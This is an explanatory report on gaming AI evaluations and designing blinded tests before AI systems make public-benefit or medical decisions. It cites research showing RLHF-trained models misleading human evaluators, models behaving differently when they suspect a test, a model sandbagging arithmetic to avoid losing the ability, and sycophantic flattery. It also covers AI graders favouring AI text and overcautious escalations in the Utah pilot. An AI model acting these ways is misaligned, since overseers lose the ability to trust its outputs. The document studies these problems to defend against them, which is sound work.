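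## Can a developer win the comparison without making better decisions?

A developer can win without making better decisions by entering many versions and publishing the luckiest, tuning a system to reviewers' tastes, submitting a stronger system than customers will get, or recruiting friendly reviewers. Most of the evidence comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where the public compares anonymous answers from AI models. The site doesn't include human answers, and a high score there doesn't authorize a model to make decisions. But AI companies advertise their scores, so they have much the same reason to raise them as a developer who wants to pass a deployment gate.

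### How Chatbot Arena works

*Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes a site that opened in April 2023, where a user types any request, receives answers from two unnamed models, and votes for the better one or declares a tie. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. Chiang and colleagues found that the public's votes agreed well with those of expert raters, but nobody checks whether the winning answer in a particular comparison was correct.

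The models do not all meet the same opponents, so a plain win rate would reward those that drew weak ones. The site instead uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method that gives each competitor a rating, *R*. The chance that model A beats model B depends only on the gap between their ratings:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((*R*_B − *R*_A) / 400))

A computer finds the set of ratings that best fits all the votes, counting each tie as half a win for both models. In the week of 16 to 22 November 2026, according to 凤凰网's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a Chinese report on the rankings, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon came first with 1527 points and Moonshot's Kimi K3 came 22nd with 1488. The gap of 39 points gives

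1 / (1 + 10^(−39/400)) ≈ 0.56

The leader would therefore score only about 56 percent against a model 21 places below it. The models in seventh to tenth place were within two points of one another, so any of them would have a nearly even chance against another.

Arena's *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode* (2026) shows that the platform, now called Arena, still uses the same basic procedure. Some votes now come from ordinary chats that the site turns into comparisons partway through. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) reports that users casting these votes favoured the answer on the left and models from the same company as the model they had already been talking to. Arena corrects for both biases statistically. The second bias could also arise in a benefits office if a file already contained letters written by the system, since a new decision in the same style might seem to fit better.

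According to Arena's *FAQ*, the company earns money by selling evaluations to businesses, including the labs whose models it ranks. Whoever runs a deployment gate should not depend on the developer for income.

### Many attempts, one published score

AI companies can test unreleased models on the site under codenames. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025), a study of about two million comparisons, found that Meta tested 27 private versions before releasing Llama 4. The public leaderboard showed scores only for models that companies chose to release.

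The best score among many versions is usually too high, even if the versions are equally good, because every score includes some luck. Singh and colleagues showed this by entering the same model on the site twice under different names. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097. Some of the team worked for Cohere, whose models compete on the site.

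Arena replied that the two copies' margins of error overlapped, so the difference was ordinary statistical noise. That is true, but a developer who publishes only the best score exploits this noise.

The size of the developer's gain is less certain. Singh and colleagues give the result of their simulation as both about 100 points from testing ten versions and about 50 points from testing 20. Arena objects that the simulation assumes an arbitrary amount of variation between versions, and puts the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. Against an equal opponent, 100 extra points would mean a score of 64 percent, compared with less than 52 percent for 11 points. If the gain comes from luck alone, Arena's figure is more believable. With 3,000 votes, a rating is typically off by about six points, so the best of 50 identical models would appear roughly 14 points too strong.

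Votes collected after the release gradually remove this advantage, but the developer still gains from having chosen the version whose style voters like best, which may not be the version with the best answers.

Arena has since started labeling models "preliminary" if they were tested privately before release, and it keeps the label until enough new votes come in. Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to go further by publishing every score and setting a public limit on private versions, such as three at a time. The policy in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* contains neither rule. Companies may still test several versions and receive the results privately.

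Repeated attempts are more serious at a gate, because a single pass may settle the matter. The benefits office's test has a 2.5 percent chance of passing a machine whose true score is exactly 45 percent, just too low. If the developer makes ten independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.975¹⁰ ≈ 0.22

The chance of passing at least once in 27 attempts is about half. A large test reduces this problem, because a machine with a true score of 43 percent would have less than a 1 percent chance of passing the 1,051-comparison test even in ten attempts. Repeated attempts mainly help systems whose true scores are already close to the threshold.

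The office should therefore register every attempt before it begins and publish every result, including those from abandoned attempts. It can then make the test stricter to allow for the number of attempts. If it permits ten, it can limit the chance of a false pass to 0.25 percent for each. This raises the pass mark from about 48 to 49.3 percent, and the office needs 1,672 comparisons instead of 1,051 to keep a 90 percent chance of passing a machine that equals the official. Banning second attempts would be too harsh, since a developer may have fixed the system.

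### Learning the test

Companies whose models appear on Arena also see what its users ask. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of the site's data. When they trained a model on different mixtures of data, raising the share from Arena from zero to 70 percent increased the model's win rate from 23.5 to 49.9 percent on ArenaHard, a test built from similar questions, but did little to improve its performance on other tasks.

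Arena replied that ArenaHard has 500 fixed questions and an automated grader, so the experiment does not show that human voters would have preferred the trained model by as much. The experiment is still a reason to be careful about reusing cases, because a developer who receives the benefits office's old test files and the reviewers' choices can train a system to match that panel's preferences.

The office should keep its cases secret and draw new ones for each attempt. It can tell a developer that the system failed on medical evidence, for instance, without handing over the pairs. Secrecy prevents applicants' representatives from checking whether the test was fair, so the office could show them the cases in confidence, or publish anonymised ones once it has finished using them. No rule can stop a developer from hiring retired officials and rehearsing in private, but the rehearsals do no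 harm if they teach the system to apply the law correctly.

### A stronger system at the test than in use

In April 2025, Meta advertised an Arena score of 1417 for "an experimental chat version" of Llama 4 Maverick, in an announcement quoted by the programmer Simon Willison. That score put it in second place, but Meta released a different version to the public, which ranked 32nd when Arena tested it, according to the technology site The Decoder (2025).

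Arena said that Meta had customised the experimental model "to optimize for human preference" and should have made this clearer (statement quoted in Willison, 2025). Arena also published more than 2,000 of the model's comparisons. Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later admitted that the company had used different models for different benchmarks and that the results "were fudged a little bit", as The Decoder reports.

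The released model was reasonably good for its time. Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick* ranks it 15th of the 101 models the group was tracking when it came out. The experimental version's much higher place on Arena may have been due mostly to its manner, and a company that chose Maverick for its Arena score would have received a model without that manner.

A developer could do something similar at a gate without changing the model. AI models often have an adjustable effort level, and the November 2026 rankings list them with labels such as "High" and "Max". A housing system could spend half an hour on each file during the test and two minutes afterwards, when the developer is paying to process thousands of files a week.

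The office therefore has to freeze the whole system, including the model version, its standing instructions, the tools it can use and its effort level. It should run the test itself, on the set-up it will use for real applications. Arena has moved in this direction by requiring a company that wants a score published before a model's general release to confirm in writing that the tested and released models are identical. Arena removes the model if they differ. In April 2026 the policy in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) also allowed developers to choose the standing instructions for a public model under test. The current policy doesn't mention this.

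A supplier can easily break a written promise by accident, because suppliers update their software all the time. To catch this, the office can run a hundred of the test files through the live system every month and check whether the results change more than they normally do between runs. When the hardship rules change, a frozen system will be out of date, so it must be updated and the new version needs its own test.

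### Length and formatting

A developer can also make answers look better. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, measured how much this matters by adding features of style to the Bradley-Terry model. In the simplest version, with length alone, the formula becomes

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*a* − *b* + *g* × *d*))

Here *a* and *b* are the strengths of the two models, *d* is the difference in length divided by the combined length, and *g* is how strongly length influences voters. The computer estimates *a*, *b* and *g* together from the votes. Dividing by the combined length means 20 extra words count for a lot when the other answer has 20 words, but for almost nothing when it has 500.

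Suppose that *g* is 0.6 and two models, A and B, are equally strong. If A's answer is twice as long as B's, *d* is one-third and A wins 55 percent of the time. That five-point advantage over an even split equals the non-inferiority margin in the benefits office's test.

Li and colleagues also included headings, bold text and lists, and found that length had by far the largest effect. After the correction, two small models, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini, fell below most of the leading models, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose. Arena's researchers later extended the method to emojis and emotional tone, in Chen, Chiang and colleagues' *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*

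Li and colleagues acknowledge that the correction cannot separate votes for a long answer's length from votes for the reasoning it explained, so it may take away credit that the model deserved. Style's effect on votes also varies with the task. Arena found different effects for answers based on web searches and went back to uncorrected ratings on that leaderboard while it studied them. A benefits office would therefore have to fit its own estimate of *g* instead of using Arena's.

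The common form and word limit that help to hide the source would also prevent most of this problem. The office can then use the statistical correction as a check. If the machine passes only without the correction, someone should read a sample of its wins and decide whether the extra length contained anything useful.

*Style Over Substance* (2025) reports that evaluators rated answers with factual errors more favourably than answers that were too short or contained grammatical mistakes. Developers may exploit such preferences without intending to. Many train their models with a reward model, a program that learns from people's choices and then scores the model's answers. *From Lists to Emojis* reports that such a program can become strongly biased toward lists or bold text even when biased examples make up less than 1 percent of the data.

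### Reviewers who take sides

Reviewers in earlier experiments sometimes recognised AI prose by accident, but someone who wants to manipulate the result can try to identify the source deliberately. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) found that simple software could recognise a chosen model's answers more than 95 percent of the time. The researchers then simulated an attacker who votes for that model whenever it appears, and roughly a thousand votes were enough to change the rankings on a copy of a voting-based leaderboard.

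The attack would take more work than this suggests, because the chosen model appears in only a small share of comparisons. In one simulation, moving the second-placed model to first took 696 votes, but getting the chance to cast them took about 45,000 conversations. The researchers worked with the site's operators to add defences, such as requiring a login, that make it expensive to hold that many conversations. At the time, the operators knew of no real attempt to manipulate the rankings.

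Arena now discards votes from users with statistically abnormal voting patterns and from conversations in which the user tried to make a model reveal its name. The second filter removes less than 4 percent of all votes.

A leaderboard can also be fragile without any dishonesty. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) found that removing the most influential 0.003 percent of votes was enough to change the leader. That is one or two votes in a set of 50,000. Rankings from MT-bench, a smaller test with expert judges and carefully written questions, were notably more stable.

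These are the most damaging votes a computer could find, so losing a few at random would rarely have the same effect. The result mainly shows that the top models were almost equal. Deciding whether a machine passes a gate is easier than deciding which one comes first. If a machine scores 50 percent in 1,051 comparisons, the office would have to delete about 40 of its wins to bring it below the pass mark, but if it scores 48.1 percent, deleting two or three would be enough. The office should publish the number of deleted wins that would reverse a pass, so that nobody mistakes a narrow pass for a comfortable one.

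Dishonest reviewers are a greater danger at a gate than on Arena, because the machine appears in every pair and a panel is small. Suppose a machine has a true score of 45 percent, and reviewers who secretly favour it make a tenth of the judgments. If they always recognise the machine's decision and always choose it, its score becomes

0.9 × 45 + 0.1 × 100 = 50.5 percent

The machine would then pass easily. Conversely, officials who fear for their jobs could make a good machine fail by recognising their colleagues' decisions and voting for them.

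The office should therefore choose reviewers who have nothing to gain from either result, such as officials from another city. It should assign the cases at random, keep the reviewers' names from the developer, and compare each reviewer's choices with those of others who saw the same pairs. Chiang and colleagues proposed a similar check in 2024, which compares a new voter's choices with earlier votes on the same two models. Such comparisons can expose one reviewer who always chooses the AI's decision, but not a majority acting together or a reviewer who cheats only in close cases. Automated graders would not solve the problem, since Huang and colleagues cite evidence that they are also easy to game.

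### When training for approval makes errors convincing

A system can learn to mislead reviewers even if nobody wants it to. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) compared models before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common method that trains a model to give answers people approve of. The models answered questions about a long text and wrote computer programs, and people had between three and ten minutes to decide whether each answer was right.

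After the training, people approved more of the answers, but the answers were not correct more often. The share of wrong answers that people approved rose by about 24 percentage points for the questions and 18 for the programs. The models had learned to select or invent supporting evidence, and to write faulty programs that passed people's simple checks.

The models were small and the evaluators had little time. A housing reviewer with the full file and half an hour might catch more of these errors. But careful blinding cannot solve the problem the experiment identifies, because blinding hides only who wrote the answers, and the evaluators were fooled by their content.

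A larger example followed in April 2025, when OpenAI updated the GPT-4o model in ChatGPT and withdrew the update within days because it flattered users and agreed too readily. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company explained that it had started training on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which probably weakened other signals that had limited flattery. In a preference test before the release, users had seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers had felt that something was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the measured results were good.

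The benefits office can use its seeded pairs to look for this. The pairs should include both errors planted by an official and the system's own mistakes, which the office can find by checking old decisions against documents, appeal rulings or later corrections. If reviewers spot 90 percent of the planted errors but only 55 percent of the system's own, the system's errors are unusually convincing and its win rate cannot be trusted. Reviewers whose choices are used to train the system should also never sit on the panel that decides the result.

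### Behaviour that changes under test

A frozen system can still act differently in the test than in ordinary work, because AI models respond to cues about their situation. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) put OpenAI models in situations where they could secretly break a rule or withhold information. The models' written reasoning sometimes included statements that they were probably being tested. The researchers found that awareness of being tested reduced covert behaviour and that a lack of awareness increased it.

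What a model reads about a task's purpose can also change how well it does the task. In *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming* (2024), Meinke, Schoen and colleagues gave models arithmetic problems. Claude 3.5 Sonnet normally answered 99 percent correctly, but only 34 percent after reading in a document that its developers would remove its arithmetic ability if it scored high. Companies have since replaced the models in both experiments, and newer ones may react differently, so an office cannot know how its own system reacts without testing it.

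The clues that reveal a test to a housing system are most likely to be accidental. Test files might all arrive on the same day, have tidier scans than usual, or come with an instruction that mentions an evaluation. The office should send test cases through the normal queue, in the normal format, and with the same instructions the system will be given in actual use.

The surest method is to choose the cases after the system has decided them. The office can draw a random sample of decisions it has already issued, ask an official to decide the same files as they stood at the time, and send the cases where the two disagree to blinded reviewers. The system cannot have behaved differently for a test that did not exist when it made its decisions. As with the labelled pairs, about 350 comparisons would be enough to detect a ten-point change. The developer should not know the dates of these retests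 either, since it could restore the expensive settings shortly before each one.

Retests of this kind still measure only what reviewers prefer. Arena has begun to add other measures for AI agents, which carry out longer tasks with tools. Its Alignment Index, introduced in October 2026, counts failures in real sessions, such as unauthorised actions and false reports that a task is complete. A benefits office could likewise search the system's live decisions for claims that the file does not support, such as a telephone call that nobody made, which might persuade a reviewer who sees only the finished letter.

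## Can review keep pace with the number and difficulty of machine decisions?

An office can keep up with a large number of machine decisions by reviewing a well-chosen sample. Difficult decisions are a harder problem, because adding reviewers doesn't help if they cannot tell which of two decisions is better.

### What a test costs

The experts in *GDPval* took an average of 109 minutes to assess an AI product. Patwardhan and colleagues valued that time at $86, using median wages. At that rate, the benefits office's test of 1,682 judgments would take about 3,060 hours, or a year and a half of one person's work, and cost about $145,000. The cost could be higher, because experienced experts earn more than the median, or lower, because the average covers only the first time each expert graded a task.

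A housing file should take less time to review than a *GDPval* task, but the office may have to repeat the test often. Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* lists Claude models released in July, September and November 2026. An office that always switched to the newest model would have to repeat the test about every two months. The table applies the *GDPval* wage to different reviewing times.

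| Time per judgment | One test | Six tests a year | Full-time reviewers for six tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 56 hours, $2,700 | 336 hours, $16,000 | 0.2 |
| 30 minutes | 841 hours, $40,000 | 5,046 hours, $239,000 | 2.4 |
| 109 minutes | 3,056 hours, $145,000 | 18,334 hours, $868,000 | 8.8 |

Whether an office can afford the tests depends mostly on its size. Suppose an official earning the same wage needs an hour for each application. A city with 100,000 applications a year would spend about $4.7 million deciding them, and six tests at half an hour per judgment would cost about 5 percent of that. A town with 5,000 applications would spend as much on the tests as on the decisions. It would also have only about 400 discordant cases a year, fewer than the 561 that one test needs. Small offices would have to share a test and check that it covers the kinds of cases each receives.

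Checking every decision is much more expensive. Patwardhan and colleagues estimated the time an expert would save by letting GPT-5 try each task, checking the result, and redoing the task if the result was worse than a professional's. Doing the task without AI took 404 minutes on average. GPT-5 needed less than five minutes, but the expert also spent 109 minutes checking and had to redo 61 percent of the tasks:

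4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404 ≈ 360 minutes

The whole process was therefore only 1.12 times as fast, although GPT-5 was 90 times as fast as the expert. Even if the model never needed correcting, the process would be only about 3.6 times as fast, because the expert would still have to check its work. An office that wants most of the savings from automation has to stop checking each decision at some point, so it needs a test it can trust.

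### Reviewing fewer cases

Reviewing only the cases on which the official and the system disagree saves the most work. The office has about 7,000 applications decided twice, but reviewers read only 561 of them. They miss every error that the official and the system share. If both wrongly decide 1 percent of the cases on which they agree, the city makes 920 such errors a year. These errors don't bias the comparison, because they count equally against the official and the system. But the system may have learned them from officials' old decisions, and the office would then automate its own mistakes. A separate check of 300 agreed cases would probably detect an error rate of several percent if there were one, but even if the check found no errors, the true rate could be as high as 1 percent.

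The office can also stop early when the result is clear, but it must plan this in advance, because each extra look at the results gives a machine another chance to pass by luck. With five looks and no correction, the risk of passing a machine whose true score is exactly 45 percent rises from 2.5 to about 7 percent. One standard correction for two looks sets a very strict passing threshold at the first. After 526 of the 1,051 independent comparisons, the machine passes if it scores above 51.1 percent, and the office can fail it if it scores 45 percent or less. Otherwise the test continues. A machine with a true score of 55 percent would pass at the halfway point about 96 percent of the time, and one with a true score of 40 percent would fail at that point about 99 percent of the time.

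But stopping early halves the evidence about rare errors. If reviewers find no severe errors in 280 cases, the office can rule out only a rate above about 1 percent, compared with 0.5 percent after all 561. It should therefore check all 561 cases for severe errors, even when the win rate is already clear.

The office could also review more of the cases in which a mistake would do the most harm. Suppose a tenth of discordant cases involve violence at home, and the office takes half its sample from them. It learns much more about those cases, but it needs 64 percent more comparisons to estimate the overall score with the same precision. Officials also have to know which cases carry the most risk. They would probably think of violence, but they might overlook tenancy papers in a foreign language that they read easily themselves, so part of the sample should always be random.

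After the handover, officials can keep deciding a small random share of applications for comparison. In the city, a 1 percent share gives 1,000 rechecks a year, and the official and the AI disagree in about 80 of them, so the yearly score is uncertain by about 11 points either way. The office would notice a collapse in the score but could miss a five-point decline for years. The rechecks also come too late for the families already affected, unless the office reopens their cases.

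For a model update, the office can run the old and new versions on the same files and review only the cases where their results differ. If they differ on 100 files, three reviewers spending half an hour each per file need 150 hours instead of 841. Some of the differences will be due to chance. The method also misses every error that both versions make, and small losses can add up over many updates, so the office still needs an occasional full test against officials.

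### Letting an AI model do the grading

OpenAI trained an experimental automated grader, based on GPT-5, to predict which *GDPval* products experts would prefer. It agreed with an expert 66 percent of the time, while two experts agreed with each other 71 percent of the time. A case where only one of the two judges declares a tie counts as half an agreement, so guessing would score about 50 percent.

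A gap of five points looks small, but the gap in accuracy may be larger. Suppose one product in each pair is really better, and the experts and the grader make their mistakes independently. Two experts who are each right 82 percent of the time would agree on about 71 percent of pairs. A grader that agrees with them 66 percent of the time would then be right about 75 percent of the time:

0.82 × 0.75 + 0.18 × 0.25 = 0.66

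That only just meets the minimum accuracy that the benefits office requires of its reviewers.

The calculation also depends on the mistakes being independent, but a grader may share the errors of the system it judges. If both misread foreign tenancy papers in the same way, the grader will prefer the machine's wrong decision every time. If the grader's only mistake is to give the machine one in ten of the pairs the machine should lose, a machine with a true score of 45 percent passes easily, even though the grader agrees with a perfect reviewer on 94.5 percent of pairs. The office therefore has to check both how many mistakes the grader makes and which side they favor.

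The automated grader in *GDPval* was less reliable on the strongest OpenAI models. Patwardhan and colleagues link this to evidence that models favour their own answers. They also excluded 12 of the 220 tasks for reasons such as the grader's lack of internet access or its inability to run the required programming language. They still recommend using human experts for grading.

*BenGER* (2026), a study of legal reasoning in German law, found a similar weakness. On average, its AI judge gave almost the same marks as blinded human reviewers. But in a test of whether GPT-5.4-mini could replace a reviewer, the model passed on solutions written by people and failed on solutions written by AI. The study had only a few reviewers, so this difference is suggestive rather than conclusive. Still, a grader that is reliable on letters written by officials may not be reliable on letters written by the machine.

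High agreement with human reviewers also means little if those reviewers hardly agree with one another. In *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (2026), the average correlation between pairs of the 16 experts' ratings was only 0.158. The AI judge's ratings correlated much better with the experts' average, but this comparison favours the judge because averaging removes much of the experts' individual noise. By a standard formula, a typical expert's ratings would have a correlation of about 0.34 with the average of the other 15.

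Artificial Analysis uses AI judges for all of its *GDPval-AA* rankings. The first version had a single judge, Gemini 3 Pro. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, version 2.1 draws one judge for each comparison from GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5. The judge sees two unlabelled products from different AI models and picks the better one. After an initial round, the program mostly pairs models with similar ratings, because those comparisons are the most informative. None of these comparisons include human work. Systems-analysis.ru's *GDPval-AA v2* reports that the June 2026 version set its scale so that human experts' work scored about 1000 points. Version 2.1 instead sets the scale by giving an AI model 1600. A benefits office could use the ranking to decide which model to test first, but not to decide whether that model is better than an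 official.

An office can safely combine the two kinds of review by running the grader on every pair, having people judge a random subset, and using their judgments to correct the grader's average. How many human comparisons this saves depends heavily on how often the grader and the reviewers agree. Without the grader, the office would need 1,051 human comparisons. With it, the office would need only about a tenth fewer at 66 percent agreement, but about 380 in total at 90 percent.

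### A shared taste for AI-written text

In a gate, the machine writes one decision in every pair, so a grader that prefers AI prose would favour the machine throughout. Laurito and colleagues tested for this preference in *AI-AI Bias* (2024; published in *PNAS* in 2025). They gave five language models pairs of descriptions of the same product, scientific paper or film, one written by a person and one by a model. The models chose GPT-4's product descriptions 77 to 95 percent of the time, whereas people chose them 36 percent of the time.

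*A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) reanalysed the 21,828 valid choices to see whether the models preferred their own writing. The models chose their own writing about two percentage points more often than expected, a difference that chance could explain. They preferred AI writing in general, so an office cannot remove the preference by buying the grader from a different company than the system it grades.

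It should probably do so anyway. Żatuchin cites a study that compared AI judges' assessments of clinical answers with physicians' assessments. The AI judges favoured models from their own family by 6.6 points in one family and 11.5 in another. Other studies in the same review are more reassuring. In one, when strong judges preferred their own answers on checkable tasks, those answers were usually right. In another, rewriting both answers in the same style reduced self-preference by a third to a half.

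All five models in the reanalysed data date from 2024 or earlier, and Żatuchin runs a company that sells measurements of how AI systems describe brands. But the data also show a bias that is easy to guard against. In the runs that recorded the order of the texts, the models typically made about 40 percent of their choices by position, picking the first or second text regardless of which text was there. An office should run its grader on each pair in both orders and treat a changed answer as a tie.

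### Should AI models review scientific papers?

Scientists are already arguing about whether AI can replace peer reviewers. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (Baumann, Pei and colleagues, 2026) says that any automated reviewer must preserve the variety of opinions that a group of reviewers provides, and must prevent authors from raising their scores without improving the science. It argues that current systems do neither.

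In a comparison of human and AI reviews of 60 papers submitted to the ICLR conference, AI reviews of the same paper resembled each other more than human reviews did. One stock question, "how does the method handle", appeared in Claude's reviews of 21.7 percent of the papers, while the most common phrases in the conference's own reviews appeared in fewer than 1 percent. The AI reviewers' scores also correlated more strongly with one another (0.49) than with human scores (0.15). This suggests that a second AI reviewer adds less information than a second person, though similar wording does not prove that reviewers make the same mistakes.

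To test for gaming, they gave a language model each paper with its AI review and asked it to rewrite the paper. This cost about 25 cents per paper and involved no new experiments. Across 24 combinations of instructions and models, scores rose by an average of 0.45 points on a ten-point scale. Some of the rewriting may have made the papers clearer, which a reviewer could fairly reward, but the more substantial changes were mostly invented interpretations that the results did not support. A developer who could consult the benefits office's grader might use the same method on housing decisions. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) surveyed 230 sources in *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* and concluded that fixed tests can overstate how reliable AI reviewers are once authors adapt to them. The office should therefore have someone try to fool its grader before relying on it.

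Baumann and colleagues also answer the objection that human reviewers are biased and inconsistent. They argue that people's errors partly cancel out in a committee, while a weakness in a widely used model affects every paper it reviews. This is a persuasive argument against using one model everywhere, though committee members can share a bias too.

In *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues, 2026), researchers at Google argue for wider use of automated review. Submissions to three leading AI conferences rose from about 17,000 in 2020 to 45,000 in 2025, and checking a mathematical proof line by line can take a person days. Their tool divides a paper into sections, spends more computing time on the difficult ones, and combines the findings into one report. They tested it on 26 mathematics and computer science papers that were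 corrected or retracted after publication. It found 26 of the 29 known errors in proofs and equations, while a single call to the same model found 16.

The experiment did not count false alarms, which matter because someone has to check each one. The team also offered the tool to authors before they submitted papers to two conferences, and more than 90 percent of those who answered a survey found it mostly or very helpful. But only 65 percent at one conference and 56 percent at the other said its feedback was mostly or entirely grounded in fact.

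Jayaram and colleagues describe four roles for AI: helping authors, helping reviewers, writing a separate review for a human editor, and taking over the whole process. They expect a gradual move towards the third role and think the fourth is possible if AI reviewers become more consistent and precise than people. They warn that this could narrow the range of opinion, weaken reviewers' skills and encourage authors to game the system.

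The two groups disagree less than their titles suggest. Google's tool currently looks for errors and suggests improvements but does not rank papers. Baumann and colleagues accept AI help with tasks whose results people can easily check. The evidence from both groups supports using AI to point reviewers to possible errors in a decision, but gives much weaker support for letting AI choose the winner.

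### When reviewers cannot tell which decision is better

Expert reviewers can also be unreliable. In *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), experts compared research reports by AI systems without knowing which method had produced each one. Two experts who read the same pair agreed 58 percent of the time. If their mistakes were independent, each picked the better report only about 70 percent of the time, below the benefits office's minimum. An AI judge agreed with individual experts 68 percent of the time, but ten pairs are too few to tell whether it was better at recognising quality or shared the experts' common tastes.

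Seeded pairs should reveal reviewers who are close to guessing. But if the machine decides cases too hard for any available expert, the office may be unable to make seeded pairs as difficult as the real ones.

Reviewers could replace the question "which decision is better?" with smaller questions that people can answer. For a housing refusal, they could ask whether the income figure matches the bank statement, whether the cited rule was in force on that date, and whether the file records the telephone call that the letter mentions. Experts do not always agree on such questions either. In *PRBench* (2025), two experts checked AI answers to professional questions against yes-or-no criteria. Their agreement was 0.589 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Two of the three AI judges agreed with the experts about as well as the experts agreed with each other, at 0.603 and 0.605. This makes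 AI more plausible for checking specific points than for judging whole decisions.

Artificial Analysis uses this approach for legal work in its version of a benchmark from the legal-software company Harvey. Each task has between 44 and 90 yes-or-no criteria. One AI model also flags claims that the source documents may not support, and another tries to dismiss each objection. If a serious objection survives, the whole task scores zero. In another of its benchmarks, of office software tasks, a program inspects the final state of the records, so no judge has to evaluate the work.

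A decision can still pass every small check and be wrong overall. For example, a refusal may get the income, the rule and the telephone call right but give too little weight to a child's illness. Checkable questions are good for catching specific faults but, like the rubrics in *JudgmentBench*, can fail to show which decision is better overall.

AI-assisted review can help when an error is hard to find but easy to confirm. A single call to the model accepted a false claim in one mathematics paper, but Google's tool built a counterexample. Jayaram and colleagues quote an author who had missed an "embarrassingly simple bug" for months until the tool pointed it out. A housing reviewer could similarly overlook one line in a 300-page file, yet recognise its importance as soon as an assistant found it. The help is much less reliable when the assistant offers only an opinion about the weight of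 the evidence, because the reviewer cannot check it independently.

The assistant should search both decisions equally thoroughly and preferably belong to a different model family from the system under test. The office can then give reviewers the same seeded pairs with and without the assistant's help. Baumann and colleagues describe an experiment of this kind that the NeurIPS conference ran in 2026. The conference randomly assigned reviewers to work alone, with open-ended AI help, or with structured AI help. Senior reviewers rated the results without knowing which reviewers had received help.

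Outcomes can show which decision was better even when no reviewer understands why. In 2026, the MASAI trial reported later cancers and *StudentBench* reported students' test scores, and neither result depended on anyone judging whose work was more skilful.

A benefits office could run a small randomised trial, with a quick human appeal for anyone refused. It should begin with decisions it can reverse within days, such as an extra week of temporary accommodation. If reviewers cannot judge the decisions and a trial would be too dangerous, the office has no good evidence that the system is ready, even if its win rate is high.

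## How do approval schemes already in use compare with a blinded test?

Utah already uses physicians' judgments to decide whether an AI system may renew prescriptions alone. It relies on concordance, meaning how often physicians agree with the system's recommendation, but they see that recommendation before they judge it, so the comparison is not blinded. The state could turn this into a blinded test fairly easily, because physicians already review every case in the first phase.

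### Utah's three phases

The pilot began in January 2026 with Doctronic, a company that runs a medical chatbot. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026) describes it as the first state-approved programme in the US to let an AI system take part legally in prescription renewal decisions. Patients can ask for another 30, 60 or 90 days of a drug a clinician has already prescribed. They prove their identity and photograph the label or bottle. The system checks a national record of dispensed prescriptions and asks about side effects, allergies, other drugs and recent changes in health. It then recommends renewal or passes the case to a physician. It is not allowed to start a new drug, change a dose or renew controlled substances.

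The rules are in Utah Office of AI Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025 despite the word "draft" in its title. It sets out three phases:

1. For the first 250 patients, a physician reviews each renewal before it goes to the pharmacy.

2. For the next 1,000 patients, the system sends renewals to the pharmacy itself, and physicians review every decision afterwards.

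3. After that, physicians review 5 to 10 percent of renewals each month.

Reports differ on whether the threshold of 250 applies to all patients or to each class of drug. The signed agreement set it at 250 patients in total, but the parties later changed this. According to the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each group of medications now moves to phase two separately, once it reaches 250 prescriptions and the Office approves.

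The new rule is better, because 250 renewals of blood-pressure tablets are weak evidence of how the system handles blood thinners. Even so, 250 renewals without a serious error would rule out only a true rate of serious errors above about 1.2 percent.

The agreement also lists concordance among its benchmarks but gives no pass mark. For a second pilot in the state, with the mental-health company Legion, the Utah Department of Commerce requires physician agreement with more than 98 percent of Legion's first 250 decisions and more than 99 percent of the next 1,000.

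### The evidence before the launch

Doctronic's application cited a study of 500 urgent-care video consultations. The AI's leading diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81 percent of cases, and their treatment plans were consistent in 99.2 percent. The two therefore gave different diagnoses but recommended compatible treatment in about 90 cases. That is reassuring if the patients would have received the same care, which depends on how strictly the researchers defined a consistent plan.

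Experts also reviewed the cases with different diagnoses and rated the AI's performance as superior in 36.1 percent, or about 35 cases. This part of the study resembles a comparison of discordant cases. But the application's summary does not separate ties from wins for the clinician in the other 63.9 percent, so the AI's score could be anywhere from 36 to 68 percent if a tie counts as half a win.

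The study also concerned diagnosis in urgent care, whereas renewing a prescription depends on whether a long-standing treatment is still safe. A system could recognise a sinus infection and still overlook a kidney problem that makes an old prescription dangerous. Both of Doctronic's chief executives co-wrote the study. The results were a reason to try the system under supervision, but not to let it renew prescriptions alone.

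### What the first results show

In May 2026, the state published results from the first five months. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the AI recommended renewal in 72 percent of cases and that the first physician agreed with 91 percent of those recommendations. When the first physician wanted more information, a second physician reviewed the case. At least one of the two approved 97 percent of the recommended renewals. The AI passed the remaining 28 percent of cases to physicians, who considered 31 percent of these escalations overly cautious.

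At those rates, 1,000 requests would divide as follows:

| AI's decision | Physicians' judgment | Requests |
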